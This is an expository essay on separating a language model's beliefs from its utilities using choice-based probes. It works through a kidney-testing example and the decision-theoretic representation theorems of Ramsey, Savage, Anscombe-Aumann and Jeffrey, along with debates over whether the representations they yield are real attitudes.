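# Recovering a language model's beliefs and utilities from its choices

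## Why a single choice does not separate belief from utility

Decision theory explains an agent's action under uncertainty by its beliefs about how likely the possible outcomes are and its utilities, or how much it values those outcomes. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain, or may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. Economists have long tried to infer both beliefs and utilities from people's choices, and researchers now attempt the same with large language models. They use choice-based probes, which are prompts that make a model choose among options, bets or actions, and infer its beliefs or utilities from the choice.

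Suppose a clinic uses a language model to decide which patients to test for kidney disease. The model reads a patient's record and answers "test" or "no test". In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put nine models in roughly this position, using patient data from a US national health survey.

The model acts as if the patient has the disease with some probability, and that probability is its *belief*. Its *stated probability* is the number it writes when asked how likely the disease is. The two can differ. A model could write 10 per cent and then order tests as though the figure were 30. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The clinic has four outcomes, since the patient may be ill or healthy and may get the test or not. Each answer is a *gamble*, an option whose outcome depends on something the chooser does not know. The *expected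 utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The textbook rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

Economists call the preferences that an agent's choices imply, as opposed to the ones it states, its *revealed preferences*. These can be inferred fairly directly when nothing is uncertain. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) had models play games in which one player decides how to split a known sum. Most models favoured an equal split, and their estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than human experiments usually find. The player has nothing to forecast, so the split reflects its preferences, or at least those brought out by a given prompt, since the prompt's framing shifted them. In the kidney test, the choice also depends on what the model forecasts, so its preferences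 can't be inferred as directly.

### The threshold

Write *p* for the model's belief that the patient is ill. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is, on the model's utilities, to leave an ill patient untested than to test that patient. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, the corresponding loss from testing somebody healthy. Skipping the test loses *M* with probability *p*, and ordering it loses *F* with probability 1 − *p*. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore orders the test when

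*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

The condition depends only on the ratio of the two costs, *r* = *M*/*F*. It becomes *p* > 1/(*r* + 1), so the agent tests every patient whose risk it puts above that threshold.

Now take a model that puts the risk at 0.2 and treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. Its two expected losses are 0.2 × 4 and 0.8 × 1, which are equal, so it is exactly indifferent. Another model puts the risk at 0.5 and treats the two errors as equally bad. Its losses are 0.5 and 0.5, and it is indifferent too. One of them sees a healthy patient and dreads a miss, the other sees a coin toss and dreads nothing in particular, and in front of this patient they behave identically. Plenty of other pairs would do the same:

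| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Belief at which the model is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

A choice to test is even less informative, because it shows only that the model lies somewhere on the testing side of this curve. After taking logarithms, the condition for testing is that log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + log *r* is positive. The first term represents belief and the second represents utility, so the choice shows the sign of their sum but not the value of either term.

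Economists treat this as a problem of *identification*. A quantity is identified if only one value of it fits the choices that could be observed. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) points out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly deal with this by assuming what people expect.

Choices cannot reveal a model's beliefs without some limit on what may count as a utility. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a utility that depends on the patient's record as well as on the action and the patient's true condition. The utility is 1 for whatever the model did on each record and 0 for everything else. Any pattern of answers maximises a utility built this way, even if the model has no beliefs about kidneys. The paper rules this out by letting utility depend only on the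 action and the true condition. This restriction is a convention that no experiment could confirm. If a model cared more about missing the disease in young patients, an analysis using this convention would treat the extra caution as a higher belief that those patients are ill.

### Wrong forecast or wrong priority

Confusing belief with utility may do no harm when predicting the model's next answer about the same sort of patient, but it matters when somebody wants to correct the model. Suppose that a patient's risk, given the record, is 30 per cent, and that the clinic counts a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. The clinic wants a test because the risk exceeds its threshold of 20 per cent, but the model declines. The model may weigh the errors as the clinic does but estimate the risk at only 10 per cent, or it may estimate the risk correctly but weigh both errors equally, which sets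 its threshold at 50 per cent. Telling it the correct risk would change its choice in the first case but not in the second.

Yamin and colleagues describe a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may act as if bothering the user were undesirable. A developer needs to know which explanation is right to decide what to retrain.

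Judging whether a model is honest also requires separating its beliefs from its utilities. Deception means knowingly misleading somebody, as Smolin and Wilder note, so whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) add in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that more accurate beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, though the two would behave quite differently. An observer who knew only a model's beliefs could not predict whether it would tell the truth or deceive.

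### Observations that break the tie

An experimenter who wants to separate belief from utility has to either fix one of them independently of the choice or find a choice that depends on only one.

The simplest way to separate the two is to fix the chance of disease. The experimenter tells the model that 20 per cent of patients with this exact record have the disease, then repeats the question with other percentages. If the model switches from "no test" to "test" at 20 per cent, its cost ratio is 4. This works if the model adopts the supplied figure as its belief.

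One can also fix the costs and infer the belief. Smolin and Wilder wrote prompts in which a false negative costs *r* times as much as a false positive, with *r* set to 2, 4, 9 and 19. If a model adopts the stated costs and orders the test when *r* is 4 but not when it is 2, it puts the risk between 20 and 33.3 per cent. They also posed the same decision as a bet that gains *r* points if the patient is ill and otherwise loses one point, and as an instruction to test above the matching probability threshold. An agent that only maximises expected points would choose the same action in all three versions, so any difference in the answers must come from the wording, noise or something else in the model.

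The switch point alone gives a model's belief only if the model takes the stated costs as its own. A model with a belief of 0.2 that accepts the stated costs in full will switch at *r* = 4, but so will a model with a belief of one third that gives each miss only half its stated weight. A trial with a known chance can distinguish them. If the risk is given as 20 per cent, the model that accepts the costs in full still switches at 4, while the one that halves the weight of a miss switches at 8. Knowing how each model treats stated costs, the experimenter can then work out its belief about the original patient. This assumes that the model discounts the costs in the same way whether it is given the risk or has to judge it.

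Some choices depend only on belief because every option offers the same prize. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the standard example for people, a choice between getting a dollar if one event happens and getting a dollar if another does. The choice shows which event the person thinks is more likely, but not how much more likely.

Manski's remedy was to ask people for their subjective probabilities and use the answers as data, so that researchers don't have to assume them. The economist Caplin traces experimental work on measuring beliefs to a 1950 paper by Brier, and credits Manski with the decisive role in the later growth of surveys. Experimenters have also used revealed-preference methods to measure preferences separately from beliefs. Yamin and colleagues warn that a language model's stated probability might be text disconnected from anything else the model does, and that the later stages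 of training may distort the probabilities it writes down. Researchers therefore have to check those probabilities against the model's decisions.

### What a language model gives the experimenter

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. After reading a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An experimenter can run the same prompt many times and count the answers or, if the developer exposes the token probabilities, read them directly. If the model answers at once with a single token, the proportion of runs that give each answer approaches that token's probability as the number of runs grows. This holds at a "temperature" of 1, the setting that leaves the model's distribution unaltered and the one Smolin and Wilder used. If the model writes out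 reasoning first, the answer depends on the reasoning it wrote, and the experimenter has to sample.

Neither figure is a belief about the patient. A model that gives "test" a probability of 0.9 is very likely to order the test, but it may be acting as if the risk were 15 per cent. The figures are even harder to interpret for longer answers. *On the attribution of confidence* (2024) gives the example of a 50-word sequence in which each word has a probability of 0.8, so the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.000014. The sequence is improbable because it is long, regardless of how confident the model is in its content. This is a good reason to use *forced choices*, in which the prompt allows only a few short answers.

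Language models have an advantage over human subjects because each new conversation starts from the same state, with no trace of earlier prompts (unless someone has added a memory). In experiments on people, a question about beliefs can influence the actions that follow it. Yamin and colleagues avoid this influence by asking for the probability in one context and the action in another. Smolin and Wilder could ask 16 different questions about each of 500 patients without any answer affecting the next.

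The same freedom raises the question of whose belief the experiment measures. Wilder, in an essay on the psychology of language models, asks whether the belief belongs to the bare model, the model with a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), or the model partway through a conversation. Different prompts can bring out personas that act in incompatible ways. The safest practice is to attribute a belief to a model together with the text it has been given, and to test whether the belief stays the same across prompts.

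Models also sometimes fail to answer. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if their software could read all 16 answers. This rule excluded no cases for GPT-5.6 Terra. For Llama 3.1 70B, an older and weaker model, it kept 95.8 per cent of the kidney patients but only 63 per cent of cases from Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. Refusals also leave gaps in the data. If a model refuses mainly in close cases, the remaining answers will make it look more decisive than it is.

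### Choice probabilities

Since repeated runs give varying answers, a strict threshold cannot describe the data. The usual repair is a *random utility model*, a statistical model in which the agent picks the option with the highest utility after random noise is added. Write *V*ₐ for the expected utility of option *a*. If the noise on each option is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance of choosing *a* takes the "softmax" form:

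Pr(*a*) = exp(*V*ₐ/*s*) / Σ exp(*V*ᵦ/*s*),

where the sum runs over all the options *b*, and *s* sets the size of the noise. For the kidney test this reduces to

Pr(test) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*p* × *M* − (1 − *p*) × *F*]/*s*)).

The chance is one half when the model is indifferent. When *s* is very small, the formula reduces to the threshold rule, and when *s* is very large, the model chooses almost at random. A language model's last step is also a softmax, over token scores, which makes the form convenient here but is not evidence that those scores are expected utilities.

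How often a model orders the test does not separate belief from utility either. If *F* and *s* are both 1, a belief of 0.3 with *M* = 4 gives testing an advantage of 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, and a belief of 0.5 with *M* = 2 gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both models therefore order the test in about 62 per cent of runs, and ten thousand further runs would only make the estimate of that percentage more precise. The noise also adds an unknown, *s*, and halving both *s* and every utility leaves all the frequencies unchanged.

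### Money

In experiments on people, researchers use money to make up for not knowing the subject's utility. They assume that the subject prefers more money to less, pay out on real bets or accurate forecasts, and infer beliefs from the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein object that this fails for a language model because it cannot receive a promised payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Yamin and colleagues also think that assuming any specific utility for a model is hard to justify. Points offered in a prompt are only hypothetical payoffs, and are closer to an instruction than to an incentive.

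Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that the traditional tools are inadequate for finding beliefs in language models, both for this reason and because the chat models of the time did little besides answer. They seem right about payment, since without money the experimenter can no longer take a utility scale for granted. But their conclusion seems too strong about choices, since one can still compare choices under stated payoffs with each other and with the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues do this without assuming a particular utility function, by testing for patterns that must hold whatever the model's utilities are.

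### What "belief" means here

The sense of belief used here comes from *interpretationism*, a position in the philosophy of mind. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Goldstein and Lederman hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder start from this formulation. A familiar worry is that interpretationism attributes beliefs to too many things, since some versions might credit a thermometer with beliefs about the temperature. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports that interpretationists such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett reply that the attribution has to explain the system *better* than an account of it as a physical object or an artifact would. Saying that a thermometer wants to be accurate does not explain it any better. Interpretationism also does not depend on a theory of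 consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* argues that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they felt anything.

Herrmann and Levinstein instead look inside the model for a representation of truth, a pattern of activity that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for counting it as belief-like. The representation should be right about matters on which the model ought to be right (accuracy), stay consistent across rephrasings and logical combinations of sentences (coherence), and work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should rely on it to produce its output (use). Accuracy alone is a poor guide. A method they tested in earlier work read truth from internal activity with over 80 per cent accuracy on common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent once the test set included negated sentences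 such as "Paris is not the capital of France". *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies the four criteria to large models. It reports strong accuracy, moderate coherence, uniformity when the method is trained on diverse data, and reliable changes in behaviour when researchers alter the representation.

The behavioural sense is the natural one for choice-based probes, and "use" is the criterion that the two approaches share. But interpretationism assigns beliefs and desires together so that they jointly predict the actions. If a belief of 0.2 with a cost ratio of 4 predicts the same answers as a belief of 0.5 with a ratio of 1, the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Wilder points out that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, so the attribution needs a standard of what a rational agent would believe and do. Decision theory supplies such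 a standard, along with theorems on when a rich enough set of choices determines the belief.

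## What decision theory can recover from choices

A *representation theorem* proves that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising some objective, usually expected utility. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched an early one in *Truth and Probability* (1926), as part of a method for measuring partial belief. He rejected the idea that the strength of a belief is the strength of a feeling, since people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. He proposed to measure a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, even if they never have to.

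The established way to measure a person's belief was to offer a bet and find the lowest odds they would take. Ramsey thought this method sound in principle but inexact. An extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy betting while others dislike it, and the offer itself may change the person's opinion. Small stakes reduce the first problem, but people may not care about such small amounts.

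Ramsey illustrated a more general method with a walker at a crossroads, who thinks one road is probably right and then sees someone across the fields who could be asked. The more confident the walker is, the shorter the detour they would make to ask. If the longest detour they would accept is worse than no detour by *f*, and reaching the right destination is better than reaching the wrong one by *g*, then their degree of belief that the chosen road is right is 1 − *f*/*g*. If *f* is a tenth of *g*, for example, the walker is 90 per cent confident. To use this formula, Ramsey needed numbers for *f* and *g*, so he first had to find a scale of value that did not depend on knowing the walker's beliefs.

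### Ramsey's procedure

Ramsey imagined an experimenter with the power of the Almighty, who could offer a subject a choice between whole courses of the world. Choices between outcomes that are certain rank these worlds, but a ranking does not show whether one difference in value equals another. The Mohs scale of hardness has the same defect, because its values of 10 for diamond and 9 for the next hardest mineral are arbitrary.

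The experimenter starts with a proposition whose truth the subject does not care about. Ramsey called such a proposition *ethically neutral*, meaning that two worlds which differ only in whether it is true are always equally good to the subject. The fall of a coin will usually do. Let *A* be an outcome that the subject prefers to *B*, and offer a choice between "*A* if heads, *B* if tails" and "*B* if heads, *A* if tails". If *x* is the subject's belief in heads, indifference between the two means that

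*x* × *A* + (1 − *x*) × *B* = *x* × *B* + (1 − *x*) × *A*,

which simplifies to (2*x* − 1) × (*A* − *B*) = 0. Since *A* and *B* differ in value, *x* must be one half. The experimenter does not have to know how much better *A* is.

With an even chance, such as a coin flip, the experimenter can compare differences in value. If the subject is indifferent between "*A* if heads, *D* if tails" and "*B* if heads, *C* if tails", then *A* + *D* = *B* + *C* in value, so *A* is better than *B* by exactly as much as *C* is better than *D*. Suppose we arbitrarily assign 100 to a day's sailing and 0 to a day of housework. If the subject is indifferent between a day at a museum and a coin flip that gives sailing on heads and housework on tails, the museum is worth 50. By the same test, a long walk midway between the museum and sailing is worth 75, and an afternoon's reading midway between housework and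 the museum is worth 25. The experimenter can keep halving the intervals to make the scale as fine as they like.

Any other belief can now be calculated as a ratio of differences in value. Suppose the person is indifferent between reading (worth 25) for certain and a gamble that gives sailing (worth 100) if a particular candidate wins an election and housework (worth 0) if she loses. The person's belief that she will win is (25 − 0)/(100 − 0), or 0.25. In general, if an outcome worth *A* for certain is as good as a gamble that gives an outcome worth *B* if an event happens and one worth *C* if it does not, the belief in the event is (*A* − *C*)/(*B* − *C*).

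The degree of belief should be the same when measured with other prizes. With a belief of 0.25, a gamble on the walk if she wins and reading if she loses should be worth 37.5. If the person instead found that gamble as good as the museum, the ratio would be 0.5, and no single degree of belief would fit both choices. Ramsey accepted that the notion of a degree of belief breaks down when choices are inconsistent in this way.

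Only the coin has to be ethically neutral, so the person may care who wins the election. If they do, the outcomes have to include the election result, because sailing after a victory and sailing after a defeat are different worlds with different values. Ramsey therefore had to assume that, for any level of value, there is a world with that value in which the candidate wins and another in which she loses.

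Conditional bets extend the method to beliefs about one thing given another. Consider two options:

- The museum if turnout is high, and reading if it is low.
- If turnout is high, sailing if the candidate wins and housework if she loses; if turnout is low, reading.

Both give reading when turnout is low, so the choice depends only on what happens when it is high. Indifference puts the belief that she wins, given a high turnout, at (50 − 0)/(100 − 0), or 0.5. Ramsey warned that this may differ from the confidence the person would have after learning that turnout was high, because the news might change their other beliefs too. If the same method puts a high turnout at 0.4, the belief in a high turnout and a win together is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Ramsey proved this multiplication rule from his axioms, along with the rule that the beliefs in a proposition and in its negation add up to one. (The Italian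 mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the laws of probability by another route, through bets that guarantee a loss.)

Ramsey did not work out the mathematics in detail. He compared doing so to calculating a result to seven decimal places when it was only valid to two. He thought the underlying psychology was false but still useful, like Newtonian mechanics. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls the theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers a replacement that doesn't need ethically neutral propositions. In *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, Bradley says some of the confusion about the theorem arose because decision theorists have seldom distinguished the problem of measuring beliefs and desires from that of justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like.

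### What Savage, Anscombe and Aumann added

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave a complete theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, an *act* attaches a consequence to every possible *state* of the world, and the agent ranks all such acts, including many that nobody could perform. Savage measured belief before utility, reversing Ramsey's order. He began with choices between bets that offer the same prize on different events, which show which events the agent considers more likely. To get numerical probabilities, he assumed that the agent can divide the possible states into ever smaller pieces. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the agent prefers a prize on rain to the same prize on 307 of those sequences, but not to the prize on 308 of them, its belief in rain lies between about 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses narrow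 the range. Once the probabilities are known, choices among gambles reveal the utilities.

One of Savage's axioms requires a complete and consistent ranking of acts. Another, the *sure-thing principle*, requires the agent, when choosing between two acts, to ignore any state in which they have the same consequence. With some technical assumptions, these axioms make the value of an act a sum of contributions, one from each state. But each contribution combines the state's probability with how much the consequence matters in that state. To separate the two, further axioms require that the agent rank consequences in the same order in every state it considers possible, and that its choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size or kind of the prize. Given all of Savage's axioms, the contributions in different states are multiples of one common utility function, and the theorem treats the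 multipliers as probabilities.

In *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963), Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached a similar result more simply by letting the experimenter use known chances. They distinguished roulette lotteries, whose chances everyone knows, from horse lotteries, whose chances are a matter of opinion. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown how to derive utilities from choices among lotteries with known chances. The agent's degree of belief that a horse will win is then the horse's *matching probability*, the chance at which the agent is indifferent between a roulette lottery for a prize and getting the same prize if the horse wins. This method works with a finite number of states. Anscombe and Aumann assumed that the agent doesn't care whether the wheel spins before or after the race. To separate beliefs from utilities, they also assumed that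 replacing the lottery attached to any one horse with one the agent likes at least as much never makes the act worse for the agent.

Only one set of probabilities fits the agent's choices, while the utilities are fixed except for their zero and unit, though summaries of the theorems often call both "unique". Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, putting different numbers on the same temperatures. The Saturday scale could run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 100 without changing any choice. Changing the scale preserves ratios of utility differences, so we can still compare the utility lost through a miss with the utility lost through a false alarm. Both theorems also assume that the experimenter knows how the agent ranks infinitely many acts, whereas a finite list of choices is usually consistent with a range of probabilities. Neither theorem applies to an agent whose choices violate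 the axioms.

The probabilities are unique only if the utility of each consequence is the same in every state.

### When a prize is worth more in one state than in another

Write *p*ₛ for an agent's belief in state *s* and *u* for its utility function. The expected utility of an act *f*, which yields the consequence *f*(*s*) in state *s*, is the sum over all states of *p*ₛ × *u*(*f*(*s*)). Now choose any other probabilities *q*ₛ, so long as every state has a positive probability on both lists, and let utility vary with the state by setting *v*ₛ = (*p*ₛ/*q*ₛ) × *u*. The expected utility of the act becomes

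Σ *q*ₛ × *v*ₛ(*f*(*s*)) = Σ *q*ₛ × (*p*ₛ/*q*ₛ) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) = Σ *p*ₛ × *u*(*f*(*s*)).

The new probabilities cancel, so every act has exactly the value it had before. With two states, beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5, and new beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, the multipliers are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Here are three acts under both descriptions:

| Utility *u* of the prize in state 1 and state 2 | Beliefs (0.5, 0.5), utility *u* in both states | Beliefs (0.8, 0.2), utilities 0.625*u* and 2.5*u* |
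|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 |
| 6 and 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 |
| 0 and 16 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 40 = 8 |

No choice among acts of this kind can distinguish the two descriptions, however many the experimenter observes.

Suppose a man's wife is about to have a dangerous operation. He thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but money would matter four times as much to him if she died, because the household would lose her income. He is therefore indifferent between winning a prize if she lives and winning the same prize if she dies. His preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, since he prefers more money to less in either state and stays indifferent whatever the prize, but Savage's theorem gives him a probability of 50 per cent for her survival. In a 1971 letter to Savage, Aumann raised the opposite case, in which money would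 mean little to the man if his wife died. He would then prefer to bet on her survival, and his choices would make him look more confident of it than he was.

Savage's separating axioms require an agent to *rank* consequences in the same way in every state. They do not establish that a consequence is worth the same *amount* in every state, and the inferred probabilities depend on that. *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, illustrates the problem with an agent who bets on exchange rates. A dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen, and the agent is indifferent among winning a dollar in each of the three cases. An experimenter who assumes that a dollar has the same value in every case concludes that each rate has a probability of one third. A second experimenter offers prizes in yen and makes the same assumption about the yen. A yen buys more dollars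 when the rate is 100 than when it is 150, so the agent prefers to bet on the rate of 100, and the inferred probabilities are about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270. Each set of choices satisfies the axioms. If the prizes include both currencies, the agent prefers 110 yen to a dollar when the rate is 100, but prefers the dollar at the other two rates. The ranking then changes between states, which violates Savage's axioms, so his theorem no longer applies.

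The kidney test also has this structure, since a miss can happen only if the patient is ill and a false alarm only if the patient is healthy. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent agents with state-dependent utilities, and people are arguably such agents.

One response is to describe consequences more fully, so that "£100 with my wife alive" and "£100 with my wife dead" are different consequences. But Savage's theory requires acts that pair any consequence with any state, including "£100 with my wife alive" with the state in which she dies. Ramsey could avoid this because his subject chooses among whole worlds and believes that the experimenter can bring any of them about, though nobody could sincerely make such an offer.

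In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested a more practical remedy: adding preferences under hypothetical probabilities. If the husband is asked to suppose that his wife is equally likely to live or die, he would rather have the prize if she dies, whereas a man who values money equally in both states would be indifferent. We can infer from the husband's answer how his utility varies with the state, and then infer his belief from his ordinary bets. Telling a model the patient's risk uses the same idea, and both methods depend on the agent adopting the supplied probability.

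### Probability and desirability in Jeffrey's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's impossible acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he attached both probability and *desirability* (his term for utility) to propositions. An agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they were true, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, the desirability of "*A* or *B*" is the average of their separate desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. The theorem requires neither ethically neutral propositions nor prizes with a constant value. But because the agent never chooses which prize goes with which event, its preferences usually determine its probabilities and desirabilities less precisely.

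A football supporter waiting for a result shows what goes missing. Set the desirability of no news at all to zero, and write *P*(*X*) and *D*(*X*) for the probability and desirability of a proposition *X*. For a suitable number *c*, multiply each probability by 1 + *c* × *D*(*X*) and divide each desirability by the same factor. With *c* = 0.5, the supporter has these two descriptions:

| News | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
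|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Win or draw | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| Draw | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Win or loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Draw or loss | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
| Loss | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

The two desirability columns rank the news in the same order, ties included. But in one description a win and a loss are equally likely, and in the other a win is three times as likely as a loss. So the supporter's preferences don't even determine which of two events is more probable. The product of probability and desirability is the same in both descriptions, but the two factors differ.

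The preferences limit *c*, because the factor 1 + *c* × *D*(*X*) must be positive for every proposition *X*. Here that keeps *c* between −1 and 1. If desirabilities had no upper or lower bound, every value of *c* except zero would make the factor negative somewhere, and the probabilities would be unique. But if an agent has best and worst outcomes, its preferences don't determine unique probabilities. James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) addresses this by treating the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely as separate evidence alongside its preferences.

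### Whether the representation describes real attitudes

Even where a theorem yields a single probability function, philosophers disagree about whether the agent really has those degrees of belief. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences that fit probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. His example replaces each probability *p* with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so beliefs run from 1 to 10. An even chance becomes 5.5, and the beliefs in an event and its negation always add up to 11. The agent then maximises the sum of (*b* − 1) × *u*, which is nine times its expected utility, so the options keep the same ranking. On this description the agent neither has probabilistic beliefs nor maximises expected utility.

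This may be only a change of units. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, asks whether such alternatives are different psychological models or notational variants of the usual one, and proposes an account of when two representations are equivalent. Zynda's example looks like a notational variant, because anyone who knows *b* can calculate *p* and nothing else about the agent changes. The two descriptions of the husband differ in substance, because they imply different choices if he adopts a new probability for his wife's survival, so one of them could be wrong about him.

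Meacham and Weisberg object more generally that being able to represent an agent as having certain beliefs doesn't by itself show that the agent has them. A bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, suffers a blow to the head and acquires the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he still prefers the course of action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although these no longer describe his mind. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems don't show that a probability function built from preferences must match the agent's degrees of belief.

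Something further has to connect the representation to the mind, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that every candidate fails. One candidate is the empirical claim that people's attitudes match the representation. This conflicts with the evidence, since people often fail to maximise expected utility. They give in to temptation when they know it is against their interests, and their beliefs interact with fear and anger as well as with preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. If the connection is not an empirical claim, Meacham and Weisberg think the resulting account of belief is uninteresting. They would rather treat degrees of belief as theoretical notions that grew out of everyday talk of confidence, and let psychologists find out how these degrees behave.

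Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), argue that someone can have beliefs without preferences. They describe a Zen monk so detached that he is indifferent among all outcomes. He may still think rain is more likely than snow. But Ramsey's test and Savage's theorem both require the subject to prefer one outcome to another, so neither can measure what the monk believes. Eriksson and Hájek suggest treating degree of belief as a basic concept that needs no definition in terms of anything else.

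Interpretationists reply that the Holmes story assumes what it is supposed to prove. They attribute attitudes according to how well those attitudes predict behaviour, so on their view a man whose every choice protects Irene Adler does not secretly want to harm her. They can also explain why the bank machine is not a teller, since a human teller would leave a burning building and ask for a pay rise, and the machine does neither. In the same spirit, Wilder uses Savage's theorem to derive a probability measure from coherent choices and calls that measure the agent's belief. Many economists don't need this philosophical claim, because descriptive economic theory, according to Dekel and Lipman (2010) in *How Not to Do Decision Theory*, aims at prediction and understanding.

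Meacham and Weisberg anticipated part of this reply. They argue that calling their Holmes impossible adds a premise about how beliefs relate to preferences, and that the theorem does not supply this premise. They are right, but an interpretationist can defend the premise as a theory of what beliefs are. The monk is a harder case because, although an interpretationist could appeal to the bets the monk would make if he cared about something, a change that made him care might also change his beliefs.

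A realist can say that the husband assigns a probability of either 0.8 or 0.5 to his wife's survival, and that his bets do not reveal which. An interpretationist who considered only the bets would have to say there was no fact of the matter, so interpretationists need the standard of rational belief that Wilder asks for. If the surgeon has told the husband that 80 per cent of such patients survive, that is a reason to attribute to him a probability of 0.8 and a greater need for money if she dies.

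## Reading a belief from bets and scoring rules

Savage's theorem requires a ranking of infinitely many acts, but an experimenter who wants only one probability can ask for a single number. De Finetti proposed asking for the price of a bet, such as a ticket that pays 1 if a particular candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. The subject names a price, and the experimenter then decides whether the subject buys or sells the ticket at that price. De Finetti took this price to be the subject's probability that the candidate will win.

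Write *p* for the subject's belief and *c* for the price. Buying the ticket gains 1 − *c* with probability *p* and loses *c* otherwise, which averages *p* − *c*. Selling it averages *c* − *p*. Only *c* = *p* protects the subject from an average loss whichever side the experimenter picks. (Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss, like those in his argument for the laws of probability, a Dutch book.)

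Many people would rather name two prices for a bet, one for buying and one for selling. Someone who thinks only that the chance of an outcome is between 0.6 and 0.8 might buy at 0.6 or less and sell at 0.8 or more. According to *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019), Smith proposed in 1961 to define subjective probability by such an interval of acceptable odds. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) describes an agent so ignorant that she would pay nothing for a bet on either of two outcomes alone, but the full 1 for a bet that covers both.

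The experimenter can also ask a language model whether it would buy a contract at a fixed price, then repeat the question at other prices. Some of the decision prompts in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) use contract prices of this kind.

### How risk aversion lowers the price

An agent's price for a bet matches its belief only if its utility is linear in the payoff, so that each extra unit of money adds the same amount of utility. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) describes this condition as caring about average gain rather than risk.

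Suppose instead that utility is the square root of money. Going from 0 to 1 then adds as much utility as going from 1 to 4, and the agent is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Give this agent a free ticket that pays 1 with a believed chance of 0.7, and ask for the lowest sum it would take in exchange. That sum, *c*, has to be as good as the ticket:

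√*c* = 0.7 × √1 + 0.3 × √0 = 0.7, so *c* = 0.49.

An experimenter who treated the price as the agent's belief would conclude that the agent thinks the event slightly less likely than not. An agent with the opposite attitude to risk, whose utility is the square of money, would ask about 0.84 for the same ticket.

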